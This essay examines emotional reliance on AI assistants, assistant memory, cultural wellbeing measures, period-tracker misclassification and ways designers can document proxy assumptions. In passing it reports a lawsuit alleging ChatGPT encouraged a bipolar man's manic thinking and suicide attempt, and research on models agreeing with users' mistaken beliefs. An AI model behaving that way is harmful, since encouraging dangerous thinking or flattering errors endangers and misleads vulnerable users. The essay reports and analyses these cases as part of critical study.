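People who discussed personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, so emotional conversation alone is not a reliable sign of dependence. Among heavier users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. A rule triggered only by emotional language could therefore fail to identify some people who are becoming dependent.

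The result most relevant to the debate about reliance is that participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and reported more dependence and problematic use. It is also the hardest to interpret, because Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to use the chatbot for longer, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out other causes, such as holidays.

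Of the 2,539 people who joined the trial, 981 completed it, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences. Those who stayed averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to an assistant all evening. The trial also relied on a value judgement about dependence. Its questionnaire measured distress at separation from the chatbot and feeling a need for it, so a person with good reasons for needing it would get a worse score.

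### Reliance that a person would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its assistant to have, and the company uses it in training. It says that Claude should not flatter users or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account.

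Askell and colleagues say that Claude can provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. They also want Claude to avoid paternalism, and suggest that it draw on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life. Most people consider flattery and encouraging isolation harmful, and moralising disrespectful. This understanding helps but doesn't settle every case, since telling someone to get out more can be kind or moralising, depending on the person.

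Anthropic relies more on judgement than on fixed rules here, although Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, would learn to prioritise protecting itself over meeting people's needs. But judgement is harder to evaluate, because it is easier to count how often an assistant mentions a therapist than how often it correctly guesses what a stranger would endorse.

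### A user who cannot go out

Suppose a 68-year-old woman with severe lung disease can't leave her flat. A carer comes each morning and her sister rings on Sundays. She spends two hours every evening discussing novels with a chat assistant, and says she would be miserable without it.

Her use doesn't come at the expense of relationships or obligations, so OpenAI's description of harmful attachment doesn't clearly apply. But she would score badly on the trial's measure of dependence. If she said she preferred the assistant to most people, the model reply would be to tell her that she deserves human connection, although she already knows this and can't easily find any.

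Anthropic's standard works better in her case, because she has thought about her evenings and approves of them. Her approval still depends on her options, since she may be comparing evenings with the assistant to evenings of silence, and might prefer a reading group that meets by telephone if she knew of one. An assistant following the standard could mention such groups, help her join one if she was interested, and drop the subject if she wasn't.

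Now suppose a man of the same age stays at home because of panic attacks. He uses the assistant in the same way and defends it in the same words. Treatment could probably get him out again, but the conversations make his evenings pleasant enough that he keeps putting treatment off. He differs from the woman in his prospects of recovery, not in how firmly he endorses his reliance. The assistant could learn this only by asking about his health, which he might reasonably find intrusive.

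Endorsement is an even poorer guide when illness affects someone's judgement. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. A person in a manic episode may enthusiastically endorse conversations they later regret, so an assistant would have to consider what they would say when well.

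Research on role-play companions also suggests that the same product can suit some users and not others. According to *Beyond Her* (2026), psychologically vulnerable users had lower and more volatile emotion scores than healthy users, both during and after use. This supports treating users differently, but it doesn't show that the companion caused the difference in scores, since vulnerable people may feel worse whatever they are doing.

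### Whose idea of a good life

Not everyone thinks individuals should judge their own reliance, so leaving that judgement to users may not be neutral. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) calls Claude's constitution "aggressively 'WEIRD'" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Rozenshtein points to the weight the constitution gives to privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing, and notes that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony first.

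For example, a young man from a close family might start asking Claude, instead of his father, about marriage. He may endorse the change on reflection, which would meet the endorsement standard even if his father sees it as a loss to the whole family.

Rozenshtein, who now works at Anthropic, also gives part of a reply by arguing that Anthropic admits its framework is "not fully neutral", and that every company that trains a language model builds in some moral philosophy, so it is better to state it openly. One could add that a user who puts family first can apply that value when reflecting. These replies answer the complaint that Anthropic imposes individualism on users who reject it, at least if Claude works out their values correctly. They don't answer the father's complaint that his son's approval isn't enough.

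Since 15 July 2026, China has barred companies from catering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or their real relationships suffer, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. The rule applies to users of all ages and covers software that simulates a person and sustains emotional interaction, but not ordinary work assistants. Services must also remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

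Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of this rule with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws leave the form of the relationship to each user's rational choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and as part of a network of social relationships.

China's rule shows how a general standard against dependence can hurt people who had good reasons for their attachment. Just Security reports that the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down user-created personas with about ten days' notice. Some people had modelled theirs on dead relatives and mourned the loss. The rule didn't specifically require this, but removing all the personas was simpler than working out which ones were harming someone.

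### What the assistant remembers

An assistant would need to know how someone's life is going over weeks or months to judge whether that person relies on it too much, and a single conversation rarely shows this. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer in 2025 that memories of past conversations could help ChatGPT understand how and why someone is struggling.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about warning signs in earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but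 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could be serious if, for instance, a note attributed a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user.

These summaries don't cover emotional reliance, so an assistant that considers it has to depend on the current conversation and its ordinary memory. Memory could help the housebound woman, who wouldn't have to explain every evening why she can't join a walking club. It might also make an assistant feel more like a friend without improving its advice. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, only participants whose chatbot had a memory praised its use of memory or personal data. Memory seemed more closely linked to feeling understood than to better recommendations, but the differences in those ratings were not statistically significant.

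The largest recent test found that personalisation had few effects on attachment. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships for five days with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile from a questionnaire, or one with no personal information. People felt closer to the assistant over time, but memory made no difference to this. People whose assistant had memory or no personal information became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose assistant had a profile did not. Memory alone therefore can't explain the decline, and because everyone used an assistant, the study can't show whether using one caused it. Five days is also a short time in which to become dependent.

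A stored memory can also preserve a mistaken belief. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examines how records of earlier conversations affect a model's tendency to agree with a user's errors. This tendency dropped sharply when the user had explicitly admitted the error. But people often change their minds without saying so. A user who said in January that all her friends were against her may be on good terms with them by June and not think to tell the assistant.

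The housebound woman may not know what the assistant has stored about her, either. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed ChatGPT records and found that 41% of memory entries contained sensitive health disclosures, and that the software had saved more than 95% of all entries without an explicit instruction from the user. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the default list of entries with a summary that doesn't show each one. If ChatGPT recorded her as lonely after one bad week, it may suggest more human contact for months without her knowing why.

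## Whose experience is left out or misread

The housebound woman could ask ChatGPT to delete a mistaken note that she is lonely, but some people can't make such a correction because the software gives them no way to record what has happened to them. A missing category is one way a definition limits what a system can recognise. Designers may also treat a common pattern as the standard for everyone, measure wellbeing with questions that suit one culture better than another, or train the next version on data the current version has influenced.

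### No way to report a stillbirth

In November 2018, Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, lost her baby 32 weeks into her pregnancy. She kept seeing advertisements for maternity clothes on social media, so she clicked to say she didn't want them and gave the reason "It's not relevant to me". She then saw advertisements for nursing bras and strollers. BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* quotes her as saying of the software that "it seemed what it learned was that I had delivered".

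Brockell was guessing at the cause from what she saw, and companies also advertise strollers to pregnant women. But the form was clearly flawed, because a woman might choose "not relevant" if she has given birth, her baby has died or she was never pregnant, and her answer doesn't show which.

In her open letter, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Brockell asked why companies that could detect a pregnancy couldn't detect its loss. She had searched for "baby not moving", according to CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies*. Facebook's head of advertising replied that users could already block parenting advertisements, but that the setting needed improvement. Brockell had tried to find the setting a few days earlier and couldn't. She pointed out that nobody had asked her before turning on the pregnancy advertisements.

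Apps designed for pregnancy had the same gap. In *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2021), Nazanin Andalibi describes an analysis of 166 of them. Of these, 72% made no allowance for pregnancy loss, 18% let users report a loss but offered no support, and 10% only linked to outside sources. One woman who had miscarried couldn't stop her app from comparing the baby's size to a banana. *Digital geographies of miscarriage* (Bagelman, 2024) criticises the app Pregnancy+ for presenting birth as a given. About one in four pregnancies in the United States ends in loss, so designers can't excuse the omission by calling loss rare.

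### The 28-day standard

Many period trackers have relied on a textbook cycle of 28 days with ovulation on day 14. *Period tracker applications* (Worsfold, Marriott and colleagues, 2021) cites two large studies of app data in which only 13% and 16% of women typically had a 28-day cycle.

Worsfold and colleagues entered records for five imaginary women, based on real data, into ten popular apps. All ten correctly predicted the next period of a woman whose cycle always lasted 28 days. Another woman had cycles of 31, 39, 30, 27 and 34 days, followed by one of 26. All ten overestimated the length of that last cycle by two to eight days.

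Part of this error was unavoidable. Her first five cycles average 32.2 days, so an app that used the average would have been about six days out, and nothing in the dates suggested a 26-day cycle. But a different measurement can reduce the disadvantage. In *Oura Ring as a Tool for Ovulation Detection*, Thigpen, Patel and Zhang (2025) compared the calendar method, which estimates ovulation from past dates, with detecting the rise in skin temperature after ovulation.

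| Typical change in length from one cycle to the next | Average error, calendar | Average error, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 days | 2.51 days | 1.23 days |
| 4 to 7 days | 3.48 days | 1.23 days |
| More than 7 days | 6.63 days | 1.48 days |

Irregular cycles make the calendar method much less accurate but have little effect on the ring's temperature method. The comparison may make the ring look better than it is, because the researchers work for its manufacturer and included only cycles in which a home test had indicated ovulation. This leaves out cycles without ovulation, which are common for some people with irregular cycles. The ring also detects ovulation after it happens, so it doesn't solve the problem of predicting the next period.

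These errors can have serious consequences for people who use a tracker to avoid pregnancy. In *Fertile-window misclassification in period-tracking applications and associated pregnancy risk*, Brondolin, Hadengue and colleagues (2026) analysed 543,167 cycles and estimated a pregnancy risk of 22% with calendar-based tracking, and 65% for irregular cycles. These figures are predictions, not counts of pregnancies. Two of the researchers founded Natural Cycles, which sells a competing product.

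An app can also have correct data about someone and still treat their body as faulty. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women who had used period trackers. The researchers then kept diaries of their own use for eight weeks. One of them has polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition that can make periods irregular. She set two apps to their "irregular" mode, but both kept calling her period "late". She preferred it when one app just displayed "This is cycle day 92". Another researcher, who was approaching menopause, used a mode designed for that stage and kept receiving predictions that her period was about to start.

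### Happiness that depends on other people

A company could ask users how happy they are instead of using a biological standard, but the questions would still need a definition of happiness, which people in different cultures may not share.

In many questionnaires, people rate how satisfied they are with their own lives or how happy they consider themselves. In *Interdependent Happiness* (2015), Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida proposed a scale based on Japanese ideas of happiness, which give more weight to harmony with others and to a quiet, ordinary life. On their scale, people rate whether they make those who matter to them happy, can do what they want without causing others trouble, and are doing as well as the people around them.

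Suppose a woman turns down a promotion in another city to live near her parents. She might score lower on satisfaction with her own achievements and higher on interdependent happiness. If developers trained a career assistant to raise the satisfaction score, it might learn to recommend the move.

Gwendolyn Gardiner and colleagues tested the Japanese scale and an American one in 63 countries for *Happiness around the world* (2020). They checked how consistently people answered the questions within each scale, which helps to show whether the questions measure a single idea. Answers to the American scale were more consistent in countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Consistency on the Japanese scale didn't depend on these traits, but answers to both scales were least consistent in African and Middle Eastern countries. A company therefore wouldn't get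 a universal measure by replacing one scale with the other.

The choice of wellbeing measure can also affect which societies seem to be doing well. In *Putting the "we" into well-being* (2019), Kuba Krys and colleagues surveyed 2,036 people in 12 countries. More individualistic countries had higher life satisfaction, but the link was weaker for some measures that emphasised family and relationships. These studies are good evidence that a wellbeing score can mean different things in different places. They tested questionnaires, not apps, so they don't show how often a personalisation system has misjudged someone for this reason. The two happiness scales also correlated with many of the same things, so the difference between them may matter little for most users.

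### How unusual lives disappear from the data

Software can influence the data that engineers later use to improve it. *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (Zhu, Sanches and colleagues, 2025) reports that the period tracker Clue advised people to hide irregular cycles from their data to improve its predictions. It also suggested that people whose cycles vary might want to turn predictions off. This advice was honest about the software's limits, but irregular cycles are common. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of 267,209 Americans in which 22% had them.

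Researchers may reduce the variation in their data by choosing whose records to include. *A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths* (2021) uses Clue records from people aged 21 to 33, partly because cycles vary less at those ages. This makes sense for studying typical cycles, but a model built on these records may work less well for a teenager or a woman of 48.

Users also change their records to fit the predictions. One woman whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed changed the dates of past periods so that the app's predictions would match her mood. One of the researchers meant to log "anxiety", saw that her app had suggested "obsessive thoughts", and logged that instead. Others stop contributing data. In *Flowing data*, another interview study, five participants switched apps or stopped using them because of poor predictions.

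These losses can add up quickly. Suppose, for example, that 220 of an app's 1,000 users have irregular cycles, and each user logs one cycle. If half of the 220 hide theirs, irregular cycles make up 110 of the remaining 890, or about 12%. If half of those 110 users then stop using the app, the figure falls to 55 out of 835, or about 7%. A model trained on these records would predict irregular cycles less than a third as often as they occur. Its predictions might then get worse for users who have them, which would give more of those users a reason to leave.

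Masoud Mansoury and colleagues simulated a similar process with film recommendations in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020). As the software repeatedly learned from users' responses to its own suggestions, popular films became more dominant. The effect was generally stronger for women, who were the minority in the data. The interviews show that people alter or withdraw their data, and the simulation shows how a system can magnify such losses. Neither shows that this has happened in a commercial period tracker, and Zhou and colleagues couldn't check because the companies don't disclose how their models work.

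### Lacking the words for an experience

The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a deeper kind of exclusion, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an important part of their lives. She calls this *hermeneutical injustice* when it results from prejudice in how a society develops its concepts. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, an American woman who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed. Wood could not fully understand what had happened, nor could she explain it. She later spoke to Lin Farley, who had heard similar accounts from students in a seminar at Cornell University. Women there compared these experiences and arrived at the term "sexual harassment".

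Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that personalisation can make this kind of discovery harder. People in a seminar room know they are all hearing the same presentation, but people watching recommended videos usually can't see what others are watching or what the software has inferred about them. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation *epistemic fragmentation*.

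They think it can cause three kinds of failure. People may never form a concept because they don't realise that others share their problem. They may have a concept that those in power don't adopt, for example when a platform moderates posts using rigid categories that users can't change. Or they may know a concept but not realise that it applies to them, like a woman who knows about sex discrimination but doesn't suspect that it explains the job advertisements she sees.

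There is good evidence that people often can't see how a system treats others. Milano and Prunkl cite an experiment in which setting a user's gender to female in Google's advertising settings led to fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. A woman looking only at her own screen couldn't have discovered this. Wood's story supports the claim that people can develop a new concept by comparing experiences, although it doesn't show that they always need to.

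The evidence that profiling prevents such discoveries is much weaker. Milano and Prunkl point out that scientists, not patients, discovered that a US healthcare algorithm assigned Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. But patients couldn't easily compare their doctors' decisions before hospitals used algorithms either. A better test would be to give some people personalised feeds and others a shared one, then measure how soon each group notices a common problem.

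Users do sometimes notice. Brown describes how Black Netflix users reported in 2018 that the service seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Personalised advertising had made it painful for Brockell to go back to social media, but her letter, posted publicly on the same kind of platform, went viral, and bereaved parents sent her messages about similar experiences. She had thought of stillbirth as a freakish event, and learned that there are about 24,000 a year in the United States.

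Zhou and colleagues' interviews provide some evidence about how people fail to apply a concept. When a tracker's prediction didn't match how they felt, participants tended to question themselves, and only two expressed doubts about the app's accuracy. One of the two used several apps at once to see whether they agreed. This suggests that comparing apps helps people question a prediction, but the study is far too small to establish it.

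Milano and Prunkl argue that fragmentation harms marginalised groups most, because they already suffer more discrimination. This is plausible, but they support it with examples and don't measure the difference. Philosophers also disagree about whether group disadvantage is necessary for hermeneutical injustice. Fricker requires a person's difficulty in making sense of their experience to result from the marginalisation of a group they belong to. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, objects that this condition can't properly account for one of Fricker's central examples.

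Brockell knew exactly what had happened to her and described it powerfully, so her case doesn't fit the idea of a missing concept. The company's form had no place for her experience, which is closer to what Milano and Prunkl call a failure of uptake.

### Recognising oneself in a feed

Recommendations can also give people words they lacked. Brown argues that to live authentically, people must understand themselves as well as act on desires they endorse, and that they often learn about themselves from others. A mother might ask a son who wants to treat cancer patients how he would feel about giving bad news several times a month. A feed can prompt similar questions by showing people what interests others who behave like them. In Brown's invented example, a married bisexual man called Hao sees many videos for LGBTQ people and starts to think about what his bisexuality means to him.

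The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people shouldn't leave judgements about their own minds to algorithms. A man shouldn't believe he is angry just because his wristband indicates it. Brown replies that Hao uses the feed only to raise a question, which he then answers himself.

Interviews with TikTok users suggest that such experiences are real. For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Angela Lee and colleagues interviewed 24 users, who saw their feeds as reflecting different and changing sides of themselves. *For You, or For "You"?* (2021), by Ellen Simpson and Bryan Semaan, draws on interviews with 16 LGBTQ users. Their feeds supported their identities in some ways but also showed them material that conflicted with who they were. In *TikTok as algorithmically mediated biographical illumination* (2023), Meryl Alper and colleagues describe how autistic people used the platform to reinterpret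 their past and, in some cases, to recognise that they were autistic.

Other users think the platform hides people like them. Nadia Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 Americans for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), and some believed that TikTok suppressed videos connected with marginalised identities. Interviews can't establish whether they were right. These studies show that a feed can help someone find a community or a name for an experience, but they don't show how often this happens, because none of them compares TikTok users with similar people who don't use it.

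A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many videos aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and distances herself from her family. But the software may have chosen the videos because of where she lives. Farah could better judge what to infer about herself from her feed if the company explained whether "users like you" meant people who behave like her or people who live nearby.

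### Mistaken self-diagnosis

The risk is greater when a feed suggests a medical explanation, because many popular TikTok videos about ADHD and autism are inaccurate. *TikTok and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Yeung et al., 2022) classified 52 of the 100 most popular videos about ADHD as misleading. For *A double-edged hashtag* (Karasavva et al., 2025), two clinical psychologists assessed another 100 popular ADHD videos and found that fewer than half of the claims about symptoms matched the diagnostic criteria. *The Reach and Accuracy of Information on Autism on TikTok* (Aragon-Guevara et al., 2023) rated 27% of 133 informational videos as accurate, 41% as inaccurate and 32% as overgeneralised.

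These figures describe the videos and don't measure how many viewers misdiagnose themselves. Even a proper screening questionnaire wrongly flags some people. Berk Ustun and colleagues reported in 2017 that a six-question test for adult ADHD detected 91.4% of people who had the condition and cleared 96% of those who didn't. About 8.2% of their general population sample had ADHD. At that rate, among 1,000 people, the test would flag about 75 of the 82 with ADHD and 37 of the 918 without it. About a third of those flagged would not have ADHD.

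A video is likely to be a much worse test for ADHD. Suppose 90% of people with ADHD and 30% of everyone else recognise themselves in a clip about losing keys and missing deadlines, and the feed targets it so well that a quarter of its viewers have ADHD. Half of the viewers who recognise themselves would still not have ADHD, because 0.25 × 0.9 and 0.75 × 0.3 both equal 0.225.

The harm depends on what people do after watching a video. Someone who seeks an assessment may finally get help after years of difficulty, but someone who accepts the label without checking may overlook depression or a sleep disorder with similar symptoms. Milton and colleagues note that self-diagnosis on social media can make ordinary behaviour seem like illness, but can also reduce the stigma of mental illness. Brown's distinction between raising a question and settling it applies here too, although watching a hundred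 similar videos may make an answer seem settled when it isn't.

### Different failures need different remedies

When an app has no way to record a miscarriage, the user is *unrecognised*. She needs a new option, and someone has to decide what the app will do when she chooses it. More accurate predictions about the baby wouldn't help. Designers should be careful about how much they ask her to reveal, since some of the women Zhou and colleagues interviewed already withheld sensitive information from their trackers. A button could stop all pregnancy messages without asking her for a reason. Brockell wanted companies to detect the loss themselves. The user then wouldn't have to find the button, but companies would need to monitor searches such as "baby not moving".

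Software *misclassifies* Farah if it treats her as a conservative. A suitable category already exists, so she needs to know what the software has inferred and be able to correct it. Better data or a better model may also help, as they would for an autistic user whose smile a classifier misreads. More categories would do little for her if the software kept assigning her to the wrong one.

The researcher with polycystic ovary syndrome was recognised and correctly classified. Her apps had an irregular mode, which she had selected, and they counted the days correctly. But the label "late" put pressure on her to change, or at least to regard her body as something to fix. A step target puts the same pressure on the man with arthritic hips. A more accurate sensor would only measure the shortfall more precisely, so designers need to reconsider the target and the language around it.

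Some pressure to change may be justified. Worsfold and colleagues suggest that women whose cycles last more than 35 days may wish to see a health professional, especially if they are trying to conceive. An app could display "cycle day 92", explain why a long gap can matter for health, and let the user record that her doctor already knows. After the researcher's period was more than 30 days "late", one of her apps stopped mentioning lateness. She liked the change but was confused because the app didn't explain it.

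## How designers can document and test their assumptions

A period tracker that calls a period "late" relies on an assumption about how long a cycle should last. If the designers write down that assumption, a colleague can ask whether it suits someone with polycystic ovary syndrome. To document any judgement in a personalisation system, a team can name the concept it cares about, state a theory of that concept, name the proxy used to measure it, list the people the proxy is likely to misjudge, and record who made the decision and when they will review it.

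### Concepts, theories and proxies

The procedure draws on *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which applies the social sciences' methods of measurement to software. Nobody can directly observe how effective a teacher is or how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so researchers have to infer these things from observable data. To do this they use a *measurement model*, which links the concept to the data. Every measurement model involves assumptions, which people easily forget once they have a number.

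A US healthcare algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because of its designers' assumptions. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and that those with the greatest needs would cost the most to treat. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals had spent less on them. The software could therefore have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

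Jacobs and Wallach also separate disagreements about how to measure something from disagreements about what it is. Suppose one engineer wants to survey viewers straight after they close a video app and another wants to wait until morning. If both want to know what viewers think on reflection, they can test which answers are steadier. But if the first engineer thinks what matters is how much people enjoyed themselves, the two disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should have such disputes openly, because expressing them in mathematics makes them less accessible to those the system will affect.

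### A record for a video feed

Alexandrova asks scientists who study wellbeing to state, at least in outline, what they take it to be. Sometimes a single sentence is enough, but this is harder when nobody has a theory. For example, researchers have measured children's wellbeing by combining figures such as infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance, without claiming that wellbeing consists of these things. A value model can likewise add up likes, comments and viewing time without an account of what wellbeing is. Docherty and Biega similarly want designers to state what counts as living well.

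The table shows an invented record for a team deciding how heavily its feed should penalise sad videos.

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Concept | Whether an evening on the feed was good for the viewer |
| Theory | An evening was good for viewers if they are glad of it the next morning, even if the videos made them sad |
| Proxy | Answers from 1 to 5 to "Are you glad you watched what you watched last night?" We ask 1% of viewers each day and train a model to predict everyone else's answers |
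| Likely to be misjudged | People with depression, who may regret most evenings whatever they watch; people in mourning, who may be too few for the model to learn from; people who ignore surveys; families who share an account |
| Decision and review | The head of ranking set the penalty at 1 on 2 March. A suicide prevention specialist wanted it higher and a bereavement counsellor wanted it lower. We will review it in September, or sooner if the average answer from viewers who search for videos about grief falls by 0.3 |

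A useful theory of wellbeing rules something out. This one rules out judging an evening by the viewer's mood when they close the app, so a colleague who thinks mood is what matters can object. A statement like "we want our users to thrive" is too vague to dispute because it would fit almost any penalty.

The team could fill in the fourth entry by using the previous section's distinctions to ask who has no suitable category, whom the software puts in the wrong one, and whom it pressures to change without good reason. Designers will probably miss some of these people unless they ask outsiders. The last entry names a person and records the advisers' disagreement, so whoever reviews the penalty in September will know that reasonable people wanted a different one.

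### Testing the proxy

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and recommend checking whether a measure gives consistent results. The table applies their tests to the morning question.

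| Test | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Do people give similar answers after similar evenings? |
| Face validity | Do the answers look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the question cover everything in the theory and nothing else, or does "glad" make people think only of fun? |
| Convergent validity | Do the answers agree with a better-established measure, such as long interviews with the same viewers? |
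| Discriminant validity | Do the answers mainly reflect something else, such as how well people slept? |
| Predictive validity | Do people who give low answers go on to set limits on their use? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the answers fit what researchers have good reason to believe, for instance that people regret staying up later than they intended? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to viewers and video makers once the feed ranks by predicted answers? |

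The reliability test can reveal serious problems with little effort. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the fault was probably in the measure. However, a score can also change because the thing it measures has changed. A viewer whose father has just died, for example, may want different videos from the ones she wanted last month.

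Convergent validity can be falsely reassuring if both measures have the same flaw. Two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both are based on arrests, which include false arrests and leave out crimes that don't lead to arrest. The team would make a similar mistake by comparing the morning answers with viewing time if it introduced the question because it distrusted viewing time.

Consequential validity concerns what people do with a measure. When US school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, the policy encouraged them to "teach to the test". Video makers might likewise end their clips by telling viewers how glad they will be tomorrow.

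A proxy could pass most of these tests and still be based on the wrong theory of wellbeing. The morning question might measure people's gladness very well, but this wouldn't persuade a hedonist that gladness in the morning matters more than pleasure the night before.

### Comparing three standards

Alexandrova suggests checking whether a result holds under several theories of wellbeing. If it does, researchers don't need to choose between them. But some results don't. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional wellbeing, so whether higher incomes make people better off depends partly on the measure.

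The designers of a feed can run the same check on its ranking. In this invented example, a team scores three videos from 0 to 1 on how much pleasure they give a viewer, how well they match what she says she wants, and how much they contribute to her personal development.

| Video | Pleasure | Stated wants | Personal development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Essay on grief | 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
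| Language lesson | 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.9** |

Each standard puts a different video first. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of videos that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Standards compared | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | Kendall's tau |
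|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and stated wants | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Pleasure and personal development | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Stated wants and personal development | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The team should first check whether errors in the scores could explain the disagreement. If each score could be wrong by 0.1, the essay and the lesson might both have a true score of 0.7 on stated wants. But the clip leads by 0.5 on pleasure and the lesson leads by 0.3 on development, so those two standards would still rank different videos first.

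Averaging the three columns with equal weights is still a value judgement. It puts the lesson first at 0.63, followed by the essay at 0.53 and the clip at 0.5. If pleasure counts for more than about 47% of the total and the other two standards share the rest equally, the clip comes first. If stated wants count for more than about 56%, with the rest again shared equally, the essay comes first. The lesson never comes last, which makes it a reasonable compromise, but it might disappoint someone who opened the app to laugh.

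When better data can't settle the order, the team has to choose a standard, and Alexandrova thinks the people affected should help make such choices. Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of wellbeing. It ended up with a broad set that included happiness, life satisfaction and life expectancy. A feed can't use this solution, because it has to put one video first. Alexandrova also proposes small discussion groups of wellbeing scholars, researchers who measure wellbeing, officials who use the results and a representative sample of the people affected. She admits that these would be expensive and might not work. A company could start with a few meetings that include bereaved viewers, and record which standard it chose, who objected and why.

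With thousands of real videos, a tau close to 1 would suggest that the choice of standard makes little difference overall. The team should still look separately at the top of the ranking and at groups such as people in mourning. Tau gives a swap between the 900th and 901st videos the same weight as a swap between the first two, though most viewers will never reach the 900th.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a fuller record for systems that developers keep updating after release. Its six sections cover who runs the system; what it optimises and why; whom it affects and how they can contest its decisions; how it works; how its developers evaluate it; and how they will maintain it. The maintenance section includes review dates, events that should prompt an earlier review, and a log of changes and the reasons for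 them.

One of their examples covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. It scores each film with this formula:

score = 0.9 × (rank by predicted rating) + 0.1 × (rank by recent popularity)

Both ranks run from 0 to 1, and the highest-ranked film gets 1. Before version 4.0, only the predicted rating counted. Gilbert and colleagues explain that the blend is based on evidence that it improves user satisfaction. A critic can therefore ask how the researchers measured satisfaction, and whether people with unusual tastes were also more satisfied.

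The MovieLens report also explains a change to the sign-up process. New users once had to rate 15 films, which took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% never finished. The researchers replaced this with a quicker method in which people choose between groups of films. But Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report afterwards, from a published history of the site, so writing it can't have caused the change.

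A second, hypothetical example shows how the log could help. Software that smooths motorway traffic turns out to slow diesel vehicles near an exit, and officials start to monitor them. Ten weeks later, residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials consult the log, connect the two problems and set up a task force. The third example, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, had no updates to log by January 2023. None of the three examples shows that a Reward Report changed a real design.

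### IEEE 7010

In 2020, the engineering association IEEE published a standard for assessing how AI affects wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, explain in *IEEE 7010* that it is a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a full standard. An organisation begins by analysing its product and asking users and others affected about possible benefits and harms. It then chooses indicators from twelve areas of life, such as health, community and work, and collects data before and after people start using the product. For each indicator, it records the source, the reason for choosing it and any changes to the wording.

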